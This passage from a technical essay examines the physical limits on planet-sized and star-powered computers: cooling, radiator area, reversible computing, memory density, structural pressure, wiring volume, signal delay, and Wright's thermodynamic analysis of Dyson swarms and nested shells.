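*V*(*R*) = 4π(*X*/*P*)³ × [(*PR*/*X*)² − 2*PR*/*X* + 2 − 2 exp(−*PR*/*X*)].

In a small machine, nearly all the space can hold hardware. In a large one, the first term in the brackets dominates, and *V* is close to 4π*R*² × *X*/*P*, the volume of a layer *X*/*P* thick over the surface. Pumping makes this working layer thicker, but the amount of working hardware still grows only in proportion to the surface area.

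Sandberg takes *X* to be 10⁵ watts per square metre. For quantum-dot logic at full speed, the equivalent layer is 1.6 metres thick. A machine of one kilometre radius could then hold about 2 × 10⁷ cubic metres of computing matter, 0.5 percent of its volume. The post gives 7.7 million cubic metres. Replacing the factor (*X*/*P*)³ with *X*/*P* produces that number, so it is probably an arithmetic slip. The post also covers running the circuits at 3 percent of full speed, on the assumption that this cuts their heat by a factor of 1,000. Hardware could then fill 86 percent of the volume, which matches the formula. The slower machine would do 5.6 times as much computing in total and release less than a fifth of the heat.

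The value of *X* is open to question. Sandberg bases it on the rate at which heat passes from a solid wall into a moving fluid one degree cooler, but a pipe can carry more heat than that. Water absorbs 4.2 joules per cubic centimetre for each degree it warms, so water that flows at one metre a second and warms by one degree carries 4.2 × 10⁶ watts per square metre. The equivalent layer would be about 70 metres thick, or half that allowing for return pipes.

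Faster flow would help further, but pumps use energy and add heat, which was part of Bradbury's case against solid Jupiter brains. The equation does not include pumping energy. Few coolants work in very cold machines, because most substances freeze and lose nearly all their capacity to hold heat. Superfluid helium flows without friction, but Sandberg estimates that it carries only about 1.2 watts per square centimetre along a one-metre pipe between 1.9 and 1.8 kelvins.

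### Adding radiators

Coolant only brings the heat to the surface. The one-kilometre machine at full speed would deliver 1.25 × 10¹² watts there, over 200 times what its surface could radiate at 300 kelvins. It would need radiators, thin panels outside the machine that shed heat from both faces. If the surroundings are at temperature *T*₀, the panel area needed for each watt is

area per watt = 1 / [2*σ*(*T*⁴ − *T*₀⁴)].

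At 300 kelvins, the one-kilometre machine would need about 1,400 square kilometres of panel. The table shows how the area grows at lower temperatures, assuming ideal black panels facing a background of 3 kelvins. The last column assumes the machine runs at the same temperature as its radiators.

| Radiator temperature | Panel area per kilowatt | Erasures per second per m² of panel |
|---|---|---|
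| 1,000 K | 0.009 m² | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 300 K | 1.1 m² | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| 100 K | 88 m² | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 10 K | 0.9 km² | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 K | 50 km² | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

A heat pump would allow hotter and therefore smaller radiators. Moving heat from a machine at 300 kelvins to panels at 600 kelvins at least doubles both the energy supply needed and the heat to be shed. Each square metre of panel sheds 16 times as much heat, so the panels can shrink to as little as an eighth of their area.

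Radiators also have to spread out. According to Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), all the heat must cross the smallest convex surface that encloses the machine, like a sheet stretched tightly around it. Deep folds and closely packed fins add area inside this sheet, but they mostly radiate at each other. Sandberg, who calls a bare sphere the worst shape for cooling, suggests a ring of radiator sails in synchronous orbit, with pipes down to the ground. For a machine with the Earth's mass and a 24-hour day, that orbit is about 42,000 kilometres from the centre. A sphere of that radius has 44 times the Earth's surface area, so the ring could shed at most 44 times as much heat as the Earth's surface could at the same temperature.

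A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the same power per kilogram as a brain, would release 8.5 × 10²⁵ watts, over a fifth of the Sun's output. To radiate that heat at 300 kelvins, it would need 9 × 10²² square metres of radiator panels. That is a third of the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, so the machine would be as spread out as a Dyson swarm.

### Spreading the machine out

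Designers could instead move the processors apart so that each can radiate heat directly into space. The astronomer Jason Wright told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that a planet-scale computer probably could not be a solid ball because "it would just get too hot". The magazine recommends a swarm, which would also catch more sunlight.

How much a swarm loses through signal delay depends on its task. If each processor can search its own part of a long list, distance hardly matters. In a weather simulation, each block of air affects the blocks next to it, so processors have to exchange data at every step. Frank and Knight analyse the second kind of task in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers* (1997), using a cube of *N* × *N* × *N* processors. Their results follow from a short calculation that leaves out constant factors. Let *s* be the distance between neighbours and *t* the time each step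 takes.

The cube can lose heat through its surface at a rate proportional to (*sN*)². If every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, the cube produces heat at a rate proportional to *N*³/*t*. If the processors stay tightly packed, so that *s* is fixed, the cube can lose this heat only if *t* grows in proportion to *N*. If they are further apart, *t* must be at least proportional to *s*, because signals take time to cross the gap. The best compromise is for *s* and *t* both to grow in proportion to *N*^(1/3).

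Reversible hardware releases less heat per operation when it runs more slowly. Frank and Knight take the entropy released per operation to be *b*/*t*, where *b* depends on the device. The cube's heat is then proportional to *N*³/*t*², and the same reasoning gives smaller slowdowns. The table shows what happens when a machine already limited by heat becomes 1,000 times larger in each direction, with a billion times as many processors.

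| Design | Time per step grows as | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic, tightly packed | *N* | 1,000 times |
| Reversible logic, tightly packed | *N*^(1/2) | 32 times |
| Ordinary logic, spread out | *N*^(1/3) | 10 times |
| Reversible logic, spread out | *N*^(1/4) | 5.6 times |

Spreading out helps ordinary logic most, but the machine has to become 10,000 times wider instead of 1,000 times. Spreading out helps reversible logic much less, so a compact machine remains a reasonable choice for it.

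### Trading speed for size

A reversible machine can also stay compact and simply run more slowly. Its heat per step falls in proportion to its speed, and it takes fewer steps each second, so its power density falls with the square of the speed. Sandberg's post writes this as a cut in power density by a factor *f* when speed falls by a factor √*f*. Since the largest radius is inversely proportional to power density, the total computing rate changes by

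*R*³ × √*f* ∝ *f*⁻³ × *f*^(1/2) = *f*^(−2.5).

With *f* = 1/1,000, each circuit runs at about 3 percent of full speed. The maximum radius of a quantum-dot machine at 3,600 kelvins grows from 470 metres to 470 kilometres, and its total computing rate increases by a factor of about 32 million. The larger machine needs a billion times as much matter and a million times as much power. It does more computing per watt but only 3 percent as much per kilogram, so it makes sense when cooling is limited and matter is plentiful.

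A machine made 1,000 times wider also becomes less unified. Its cycles are slower, so the largest region a signal can cross in one cycle is 32 times wider, but the machine contains about 32,000 times as many of these regions.

Earley reaches the same exponent by a more general route. He assumes a maximum flow of energy through each square metre and a maximum density of hardware, so surface area *A* limits power and volume *V* limits the number of computing elements. The best sustained rate for a reversible machine is then proportional to √(*AV*), which is *R*^(2.5) for a sphere of radius *R*. The best rate for ordinary logic is proportional to *A*, or *R*². The argument covers quantum and classical machines, but reversible designs that rely on fast-moving parts lose too much energy in collisions and achieve only *R*² scaling. Earley's most practical example is a chemical computer whose molecules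 drift slowly through their reactions with a slight push forwards.

Earley also finds that the parts should all run at the same speed. If half of a reversible machine ran twice as fast and the other half stood idle, the machine would do the same work but release twice the heat.

Under these rules, the Earth-sized machine at 300 kelvins would compute about 17,000 times as much by running all its circuits slowly as by running a tiny fraction of them at full speed. Quantum-dot circuits filling the whole volume would have to run at about 1/17,000 of full speed to stay within the heat limit. At full speed, less than four billionths of them could run within the same limit, and the rest would have to stay idle.

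### Reversible computing or storage

Sandberg concludes that any planet-sized machine will either use reversible computing or consist mostly of passive storage. Earley likewise notes that the idle interior of an irreversible machine could hold memory, as long as that memory released almost no heat.

The conclusion applies to compact machines. A machine with the mass of a planet, spread out around a star, could use ordinary processors throughout if it had enough power and radiator area and its tasks could be done despite the signal delays between its parts.

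The reversible option depends on heat falling as the machine slows down. In the Earth-sized example, heat has to fall in proportion to speed over a 17,000-fold range, and any fixed source of heat, such as leaking current, would end the gain earlier. The software also has to suit reversible hardware. Frank and Knight show an advantage for simulating reversible physical systems, but they warn that for other tasks the extra memory and steps needed to avoid erasures may outweigh the benefit.

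Storage needs cooling too, because correcting an error involves erasing information, which releases heat. Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular memory could hold 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. If such memory filled the Earth-sized machine, a limit of 8 × 10³⁷ erasures a second would allow each bit only one correction every 2,000 years or so. Sandberg's illustrative error rate, one error per million bits each second, is about 66,000 times higher than that limit allows. The machine would need bits held as firmly as the atoms in diamond, good shielding from cosmic rays, or much less memory per cubic metre.

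Most of an Earth-sized machine would be storage, but it could still run 1.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of its matter at the brain's power density. That is the mass of about 10¹⁶ human brains, or more than a million for every person alive.

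## How much matter a planet-sized machine needs

Most of an Earth-sized machine would be storage, so the amount of matter it needs depends mainly on how few atoms can store a bit. The rest would be structure and the wiring between processors, which takes up far more room than the processors.

### Atoms per bit

Sandberg bases his figure of 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre on the work of the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who proposed storing data along chains of carbon atoms, with a hydrogen atom representing one value of a bit and a fluorine atom the other. After allowing for packing and for the devices that read the chains, Drexler estimated about ten atoms per bit. Sandberg's conversion assumes the density of diamond, about 1.8 × 10²³ atoms per cubic centimetre, so his figure allows about 35 atoms per bit. That looks cautious compared with Drexler's estimate, and it is close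 to the 32 atoms per bit that DNA already uses.

A design based on a laboratory memory comes within a factor of about 30 of this density. Physics Today's *News publications place a kilobyte rewritable atomic memory within physics history* describes a flat memory, built by Sander Otte's group at Delft, that uses single atoms as bits and has a density equivalent to 500 terabits on 6.5 square centimetres. The group suggested stacking such layers 5 nanometres apart, which would give 1.5 × 10²⁰ bits per cubic centimetre. The microscope that moves the atoms is still far too slow for practical use.

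At Drexler's density, diamond-like memory with the mass of the Earth would hold about 8.5 × 10⁴⁸ bits.

The theoretical maximum is much higher. The *Bekenstein bound*, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits a sphere with mass *M* in kilograms and radius *R* in metres to 2.6 × 10⁴³ × *MR* bits. Above this limit, quantum uncertainty would make some of the sphere's states impossible to tell apart. A cubic centimetre of diamond could hold up to 6 × 10³⁸ bits under this bound, about 10¹⁷ times Drexler's figure.

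The bound is so loose because it covers every possible state of the sphere's mass-energy, including states in which no atoms survive, while a molecular memory uses only the arrangement of intact atoms. The gap widens with size because, at constant density, the bound grows as *R*⁴ and molecular storage only as *R*³. For a planet-sized machine, the bound is more than 10²⁶ times what molecules could store, so it does not constrain the design.

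### How large a solid ball can be

A solid ball has to bear its own weight, and the pressure is greatest at the centre. For a sphere of uniform density *ρ* and radius *R*, with *G* the gravitational constant, it follows in three steps:

1. At a distance *r* from the centre, only the matter further in exerts a net pull. Its mass is (4/3)π*ρr*³, so gravity there is (4/3)π*Gρr*.
2. A thin layer of thickness d*r* therefore adds a pressure of (4/3)π*Gρ*²*r* d*r*.
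3. Adding up the layers from the centre to the surface gives *P* = (2/3)π*Gρ*²*R*².

Sandberg roughly estimates the pressure that would crush diamond by assuming that the crystal collapses when the energy needed to push two neighbouring atoms together equals the energy of the bond between them. With a bond energy *E* of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and a bond length *l* of 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the critical pressure is *E*/*l*³, or 1.64 × 10¹¹ pascals. A diamond ball with a radius of about 9,760 kilometres would reach this pressure at its centre. Such a ball would have about 1.5 times the Earth's radius and 2.3 times its mass.

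This limit applies only to engineered structures. The same formula gives 1.7 × 10¹¹ pascals for a uniform ball with the Earth's mass and radius, and the pressure at the real Earth's centre is about twice that because the core is dense. Rock and iron survive there in compressed form, but a machine that relied on the exact positions of its atoms might not. Sandberg's model of a collapsing crystal is very simple, so the true limit could easily differ by a factor of two.

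A lighter material would allow a larger machine. Sandberg notes that halving the density doubles the maximum radius and quadruples the mass, but lengthens signal delays. This assumes that the lighter material is just as strong. If the designer halves the density by leaving holes in the diamond, only half as much material carries the load, and both radius and mass grow by only about 41 percent.

Sandberg also considers other ways to hold up a larger body. Spinning it would offset part of its weight. Streams of magnetic pellets could be fired in loops through the structure, pushing outwards on it wherever magnets turned them. The pellets would lose energy as radiation at every turn. Electrical repulsion could also cancel gravity if every part were given the same kind of charge.

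The charge required is small, about one missing electron for every 10¹⁷ carbon atoms, but at the surface of a diamond ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres it would produce a field of about 10¹¹ volts per metre. An electron crossing a single carbon bond in that field would gain four times the energy of the bond, so the field would probably tear the surface apart. The ball would also attract oppositely charged particles from space. Separate smaller bodies in orbit would avoid the pressure problem without needing a charge.

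### Which elements would run short

Sandberg's diamond-like sphere, which he calls *Zeus*, has a radius of 9,000 kilometres. It would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ kilograms of carbon, 1.8 times the mass of the Earth.

The inner solar system could not supply enough carbon for Zeus. All its planets and asteroids together have barely more mass than Zeus, and very little of that mass is carbon. The Earth's crust is nearly half oxygen and more than a quarter silicon by mass, with well under 1 percent carbon. Some asteroids contain a few percent carbon, but the whole asteroid belt has only about 3 percent of the Moon's mass. The giant planets have more carbon in total, but much of it is in methane, mixed with enormous amounts of hydrogen and helium. Sandberg suggests taking carbon from their cores or from the Sun.

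Carbon makes up roughly a sixth of the Sun's matter heavier than hydrogen and helium. If the same were true of the heavier elements in the rest of the solar system, there would be more than enough carbon for two machines like Zeus. This assumption is generous because carbon makes up a much smaller share of the rocky planets.

Fluorine would run out before carbon in a machine filled with Drexler's memory. If fluorine atoms represented half the bits, a sphere the size of Zeus would need 2.4 × 10²³ kilograms of fluorine, nearly three-quarters of the mass of Mercury. The Sun has thousands of carbon atoms for every fluorine atom. A fluorine shortage is easier to design around than a carbon shortage, because any two kinds of atoms or groups of atoms that a reading device can tell apart could represent the bits.

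A machine could also use more common materials. Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, describes brain-like networks that compute with superconducting electronics and send signals as light. He argues that asteroids contain the silicates and superconductors these networks need, but doesn't say how much. Silicon and oxygen are plentiful in rock, but many superconducting devices rely on niobium, a trace element, so superconducting metals would probably run short first.

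### Why wiring takes up so much room

According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), wires already take up most of a chip's volume, in up to 16 layers, and cause most of the delay in its circuits.

As a circuit gets larger, its wiring grows at a rate that depends on what the circuit does. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* gives a rule of thumb that the number of wires rises as a power of the number of logic gates. The wires in memory form a grid, so four times as many bits need only twice as many wires. Processors need longer and more varied connections.

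Brains face the same problem. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, estimate that if every neuron in the human cortex connected directly to every other, the wiring would make the brain so large that signals would take seconds to arrive. With dense connections between neighbours and only one long connection per neuron, the delay falls to about 20 milliseconds. Engineers call this arrangement a *small-world network*, because a short chain of links joins any two points even though most links are local. Long fibres threaded between neighbouring neurons would push them apart and delay the signals between them. Wen and Chklovskii argue that this is why most of the brain's long fibres are in white matter, separate from the local circuits in grey matter.

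Sandberg gives Zeus a similar layout, with processors and memory in a thin outer layer, like the cortex of a brain, and long links running through the interior. He considers this the most compact arrangement, and geometry supports this. Straight links between random points on a sphere's surface fill the interior evenly. If the same number of links joined random points throughout the sphere, they would be shorter on average, but at the centre they would be packed 2.6 times as densely as in the surface layout.

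### Checking the figures for Zeus

The thickness of the outer layer follows from a few assumptions about its *nodes*, the small units that process or store data:

1. A node is 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in a trillionth of a second, which is the time one switch takes to flip. Its volume is 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres.
2. Each node has 100 links, and 1 percent of links are long. Since every link joins two nodes, there is one long link for every two nodes.
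3. A long link is on average 1.33 times the sphere's radius, or 12,000 kilometres. With a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, it takes up 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ cubic metres.
4. Each node's half of a link therefore takes up 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres, about 2,200 times as much as the node itself.
5. Dividing the sphere's volume of 3.05 × 10²¹ cubic metres by this amount gives 5.1 × 10²⁸ nodes. Together they would form a layer about 1,350 metres thick.

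Sandberg's ratio of 2,200 and his thickness of 1,350 metres are both correct on these assumptions. His node count of 5 × 10³⁷ is not. That many nodes would fill a volume about the size of the Sun. The count is too high by a factor of a billion, which is the number of cubic metres in a cubic kilometre, so he may have mixed up units. The error carries over into several of his other results:

| Quantity | Sandberg's figure | Recalculated |
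|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Links, short and long | 2.5 × 10³⁹ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Operations per second, one processor per node | up to 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Bits, if the layer were all storage | up to 10⁴⁷ | 7 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Erasures per node at 4 kelvins | one every two days (implied) | 5,000 a second |

The storage figure is only about 15 times too high, so Sandberg must have calculated it differently. The operation counts in both columns may be too low. He points out that each node would be a cluster of many processors, which could raise the total by up to 12 orders of magnitude if cooling allowed.

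With fewer nodes sharing the same cooling, each can erase far more bits. But at a trillion steps a second, 5,000 erasures a second is only one every 200 million steps, so Zeus would still have to compute almost entirely reversibly.

### How firm the wiring limit is

The thickness of the layer does not depend on the size of the machine. A sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume but needs links twice as long, so it has room for four times as many nodes, and its surface area is also four times as large. Wiring, like heat, therefore limits the working part of the machine to growing only with its surface area.

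Zinoviev (2011), in *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers*, found this pattern in a much smaller machine. He modelled a supercomputer with 50,000 processors on the surface of a sphere and copper wires inside it. Cooling the processors and switches required a sphere 0.8 metres across, cooling the circuits that drive signals down the wires required 4.9 metres, and the wires themselves required 9.8 metres. The diameter grew with the square root of the computer's performance, so performance was again proportional to surface area.

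Sandberg's wires may be too thin to carry the infrared light that Shainline favours. Their cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres is 0.1 micrometres on each side, while the light has a wavelength of 1.5 micrometres, and a channel much narrower than the wavelength cannot confine light well. Links one micrometre wide would take up 100 times as much room and reduce the layer to 13.5 metres.

Beams of light can cross in empty space without interfering, so Zinoviev proposed replacing the copper with lasers shining across a hollow sphere. By his figures, the links would then need a sphere only 2 metres wide. This works less well for a planet because beams spread. An infrared beam from a 0.3-millimetre emitter would be about 60 kilometres wide after 12,000 kilometres. Keeping it narrow would take lenses about 4 metres across, which many nodes would have to share.

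Sharing would also save space in a solid machine. If 1,000 nodes shared each long link, nodes could fill nearly a third of the sphere, and it would hold about 700 times as many of them. Shainline warns that messages on shared lines have to queue, which adds delay. Even so, giving every node its own 12,000-kilometre fibre seems wasteful if the machine is too cold to use much of the fibre's capacity. The 1,350-metre layer seems to reflect one particular design, and a better network could probably relax that limit until cooling became the main constraint.

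### Signal delay

The parts of a machine can synchronise only as fast as signals can cross it. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the example of a machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross it, so the whole machine can synchronise at most 25 times a second, or half that if each part has to send a request and wait for the reply.

Light in a vacuum would cross Zeus about 17 times a second. In solid diamond, light travels at about 40 percent of that speed and would cross about 7 times a second. The table shows the widest machine that a signal travelling through a vacuum can cross in one cycle at different clock speeds.

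| Cycles per second | Maximum width |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30 cm |
| 1 million | 300 m |
| 1,000 | 300 km |
| 25 | 12,000 km |

Shainline applies the same rule to brains. Groups of neurons that work together tend to fire in rhythm, and he assumes that a signal must cross the group within one beat. Signals in the human cortex travel at about 2 metres a second, and the rhythms that coordinate the whole cortex run at about 6 beats a second. Given the area each neuron takes up, the rule gives a maximum of 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, close to the actual number of about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. The match is only suggestive, since the speed and the rhythm both vary, but it is consistent with signal delay limiting how large a brain can usefully be.

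His optical networks would have components about 1,000 times wider than a biological synapse, the junction between two neurons. Light is so much faster than nerve signals that a network running at the brain's rhythm could still have ten billion times as many synapses.

### The case for smaller machines

Critics of planet-sized computers argue that these delays make the machines pointless. A delay of 0.04 seconds hardly matters at human thinking speed, but for a mind running a million times faster, it would be like waiting 11 hours. These critics favor a much smaller machine that can make full use of fast hardware.

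Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, provide a way to test the argument. They treat a computer as a uniform substance in which every cubic metre performs the same number of operations per second. Leaving out the time needed to fetch data from outside, a simplified version of their formula is

time = *W*/(*qv*) + *v*^(1/3)/*c*,

where *W* is the number of operations, *q* the operations per second in each cubic metre, *v* the volume used and *c* the speed of light. The first term is the time spent computing, which falls as more of the machine joins in. The second is the time a signal needs to cross the part in use, which rises. The total is lowest when *v* = (3*cW*/*q*)^(3/4). A task with 16 times as many operations should use 8 times the volume, and it takes twice as long.

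Suppose a machine the size of Zeus performs 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second, spread evenly through its volume. Using the whole machine for a task would be worthwhile only if the task required at least about 10³⁹ operations between one machine-wide exchange of data and the next. A task with 10²⁷ operations between exchanges would finish soonest on a part of the machine about 20 kilometres across.

Some common calculations need such exchanges constantly. In a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, every output depends on every input. Karp and colleagues estimate that hardware a billion times denser than the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, could run very large transforms at most about 1,000 times faster. Multiplying large tables of numbers is much less limited, because each result depends on only a small part of the data. Lloyd similarly distinguishes tasks that divide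 into parallel parts or need a lot of memory, which favour a large machine, from tasks that must run one step after another, which favour concentrating the energy in a small space.

The critics are therefore right about any single task that needs frequent contact between all its parts. But a large machine can run many such tasks side by side, each in a small enough region. Its total output and memory still grow with size, and a small machine's only advantage is that it is cheaper.

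A large machine can also combine fast and slow processes. Sandberg proposes a hierarchy of subsystems that are each synchronised internally and exchange results more slowly. He points to the human brain, where low-level circuits handle most perception and movement before the slower conscious mind becomes aware of them. In Shainline's version, regions the size of a large data centre would each combine their information every microsecond, and an Earth-sized network would combine the results of thousands of regions several times a second.

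### One mind or many

Such a hierarchy could be a single mind, a population of separate ones, or both. In a reply to a reader of his blog, Sandberg says a Jupiter brain could hold one gigantic intellect spread over billions of processors or "a society of minds living in virtual realities".

Shainline thinks that whether a large system is one mind or many depends on how fast it runs. He expects networks on separate asteroids, running at a thousand cycles a second or more, to be separate minds, because signals between them would take several seconds or longer. Their messages would be like speech between people, and the asteroid belt would be a "community of cognitive entities". By the same test, Zeus could be one mind only if that mind ran at no more than 17 cycles a second. Faster minds would have to fit inside smaller regions, but they could exist within the slower one.

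The test may be too strict, because a feeling of unity may not require much synchronisation. Sandberg notes that people experience their minds as unified despite delays of several hundred milliseconds, and even after surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. He estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres, more than the width of Zeus, before signal delay began to slow it down.

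Long delays may not matter much for what a planet-sized machine can do. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a kind of intelligence made up of many smaller intellects. Such an intelligence does best on problems that divide into parts, and it improves when more intellects join or when they organise themselves better. Such problems also suit a machine with long delays.

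The amount of communication matters as well as the delay. Sandberg puts the minimum energy needed to send one bit at *kT*, where *T* measures the noise in the channel. If all that energy became heat, each node in a version of Zeus at 4 kelvins could send about 3,500 bits a second, even if the machine used its whole cooling capacity for messages. A node would take nearly 300 million steps for every bit it sent. Sandberg expects the machine to recover most of the energy, and recovering 99.9 percent would reduce this to 300,000 steps. Nodes that exchange so little would mostly work on their own, so a cold machine of this kind would probably resemble a society more than a single mind.

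## Whether matter or energy runs out first around a star

A machine spread around a star uses starlight for energy and solid matter from the star's planets to build its panels. The panels catch the light and later shed the same energy as heat. Adding panels catches more light until the machine catches all of it. After that, extra panels can only make the machine larger and colder, which reduces the energy needed to erase each bit.

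### How many erasures a star can power

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives the largest number of erasures per second that a closed shell of panels could carry out with a star's light:

*r* = (4/3) × *L*/(*kT* ln 2) × (1 − *T*/*T*ₛ)

Here *L* is the star's output in watts, *T* is the temperature of the radiators and *T*ₛ is the temperature of the star's surface. The middle term is the star's power divided by the Landauer limit at the radiators' temperature. The other two terms come from an account of entropy:

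1. Thermal radiation at temperature *T* carries away 4/(3*T*) of entropy per joule, a third more than heat that flows into a solid or liquid at that temperature. Wright explains this by imagining a cold radiator that warms up as the power through it rises. The first watts leave while it is still cold, when each joule carries more entropy.
2. Starlight therefore brings in (4/3)*L*/*T*ₛ of entropy every second, and the panels send out (4/3)*L*/*T*.
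3. The difference, (4/3)*L*(1/*T* − 1/*T*ₛ), is all the new entropy the machine can get rid of.
4. Each erasure produces *k* ln 2 of entropy, and dividing by this gives the formula.

The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvins. Its light could power 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second in a computer with radiators at 300 kelvins. That is about two billion times as many as an Earth-sized machine could perform if it shed heat only from its own surface, also at 300 kelvins.

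The figure is an upper limit because Wright assumes perfect engines and no heat returning from the panels to the star. Preventing that return would take optical circulators, which send incoming and outgoing light along different paths. With a more realistic engine, in which heat takes time to flow, the figure at 300 kelvins falls by about 19 percent. The formula counts erasures rather than steps, so a reversible computer might perform more steps with the same light, although it would still have to shed the entropy from correcting its errors.

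### Why extra mass adds so little

A larger shell is colder and supports more erasures, but the gain is small for the mass it takes:

1. A shell of radius *R* has to radiate the star's whole output, so 4π*R*² × *σT*⁴ = *L*. Its temperature therefore falls as 1/√*R*.
2. If every square metre of panel has the same mass, the total mass *M* grows as *R*², and the temperature falls as *M*^(−1/4).
3. When *T* is far below *T*ₛ, the number of erasures grows as 1/*T*, and therefore as *M*^(1/4).

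Doubling the mass adds only 19 percent to the number of erasures, so doubling the erasures takes 16 times the mass. Better engines cannot add much either. Wright calculates that a shell at 300 kelvins could already turn about 95 percent of the starlight into useful work.

If the star's output can vary too, the same steps give a rate proportional to *L*^(3/4) × *M*^(1/4). One percent more light raises the erasure rate by 0.75 percent, and one percent more panel material raises it by 0.25 percent. Once the panels enclose the star, neither light nor matter is strictly the binding constraint, because more of either would help, but the same percentage increase in light helps three times as much.

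### Where scarce panels belong

Until there are enough panels to catch most of the light, they do best close to the star. Light weakens with the square of the distance, while efficiency improves only slowly as a panel moves outward and cools, so a panel gains more from brighter light than from running colder. For ordinary work, Wright puts the best distance at about 1.6 times the star's radius. The same reasoning gives about 1.8 times for erasures, where a panel would be at three-quarters of the star's temperature, or 4,350 kelvins for the Sun.

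No material made of molecules would survive that, so in practice the panels should be as close to the star as the hardware can withstand. A panel at 1,000 kelvins supports about 32 times as many erasures per second as the same panel at 300 kelvins. At this stage matter is the limiting factor, because the panels would only have to be further out if the star were brighter.

As panels accumulate, they shade one another. Wright models a swarm on random orbits whose total panel area is *τ* times the area of a sphere at the same distance. It catches a fraction 1 − e^(−*τ*) of the light. Moving the panels outwards reduces the shading but lets more light escape through the gaps. For computing, the best distance is about 70 percent of the radius at which the same panels would form a closed shell. The panels then have about twice the area of a sphere at that distance and catch about 86 percent of the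 light. Wright concludes that a mature swarm would probably never completely hide its star.

### Whether nested shells help

The Matrioshka brain depends on the idea that an outer shell can reuse the heat of an inner one. Wright finds that this reuse adds nothing at the Landauer limit.

Suppose the inner shell is at 1,000 kelvins and the outer shell at 300. By the entropy account above, the inner shell's erasures are proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/5,800 and the outer shell's to 1/300 − 1/1,000. The 1/1,000 terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/300 − 1/5,800, the same as for the outer shell alone. The inner shell would carry out 26 percent of the erasures without raising the total. With the more realistic engines, adding it would lower the total by about 19 percent, because the energy would pass through two imperfect conversions instead of one.

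Wright makes an exception for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, if the energy they use per operation does not depend on temperature. A joule then does as much computing in a warm shell as in a cold one, and each shell can reuse almost all of the star's output. He calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvins, could together do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output. An unlimited number of shells over the same range could do 5.4 times the star's output. Energy is still conserved, because the same joules pass outwards from shell to shell and become less useful at each step.

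Present chips use hundreds of millions of times as much energy as the Landauer limit, so the exception would apply to a swarm built from similar chips. But an outer shell at 10 kelvins would need 100 million times the area of the one at 1,000 kelvins. The first three shells alone would give a factor of 2.2 and, if made of film weighing 5 grams per square metre, would have about the mass of Mercury.

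Wei Dai had raised a version of this criticism much earlier on the extropians' mailing list, objecting that Bradbury's design was inefficient because each computing element would heat the others. Bradbury (1999) replied in *Reversible computing & MBrains* that every shell would radiate only outwards, so its waste heat would power the next. Wright's calculation confirms that the heat can be reused, but it removes the advantage that Bradbury expected for efficient computers. It also conflicts with Bradbury's earlier estimate that a single shell would use only about 30 percent of a star's energy.

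Dai had instead proposed a cold central computer that never erased anything and sent its unwanted bits to separate erasure sites at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. This fits Wright's result better, since the coldest radiators allow the most erasures per joule. Bradbury found the idea of using black holes interesting but doubted it would be easy in practice.

He had another reason for nesting, which Wright's analysis does not cover. Computers made of titanium carbide, diamond, silicon or superconductors tolerate different maximum temperatures. If each material orbits as close to the star as it can without melting, the machine can use more of the solar system's elements and keep its signal delays short. Nested shells could still make sense if the supply of particular elements is the limit, even though they save no energy.

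### The case for cold, distant panels

In *Slysh haloes*, a preprint from August 2026, Garrett accepts Wright's scaling laws but questions his assumption that mass is the main limit. A Slysh halo is a sparse swarm of computing panels in the outer part of a planetary system, where the surroundings are at about 5 to 28 kelvins. Around the Sun, this region lies at roughly 100 to 3,000 times the Earth's distance. The halo is named after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient structures around stars would run cold.

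Garrett argues mainly that distant panels cool to 10 kelvins without refrigerators, which reduces the energy needed per erasure thirtyfold. Superconductors would also work there. Magnesium diboride, for example, becomes superconducting at 39 kelvins, the temperature of objects about 51 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

Sunlight at 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun delivers only about 0.005 watts per square metre, but Garrett shows that this does not change the area a halo needs. The light that powers a panel also sets its temperature, so a panel large enough to shed a given amount of heat at that temperature is also large enough to collect that much power.

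What the halo does need is a great deal of film. Its mass is the radiator area needed to shed *P* watts, with space at 2.7 kelvins, multiplied by *a*, the film's areal density (its mass per square metre):

*M* = *Pa* / [2*σ*(*T*⁴ − 2.7⁴)].

The table gives Garrett's results for film of 5 grams per square metre at 12 kelvins. Current solar-sail membranes weigh 1 to 10 grams per square metre, not counting supporting structure.

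| Power | Example | Panel mass | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ W | present human use | 4 × 10¹³ kg | 0.2 of Halley's comet |
| 7 × 10¹⁹ W | a halo that existing surveys could detect at 33 light-years | 1.5 × 10²⁰ kg | 0.2 of the dwarf planet Ceres |
| 3.8 × 10²² W | a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output | 8 × 10²² kg | 1.3 Kuiper belts |
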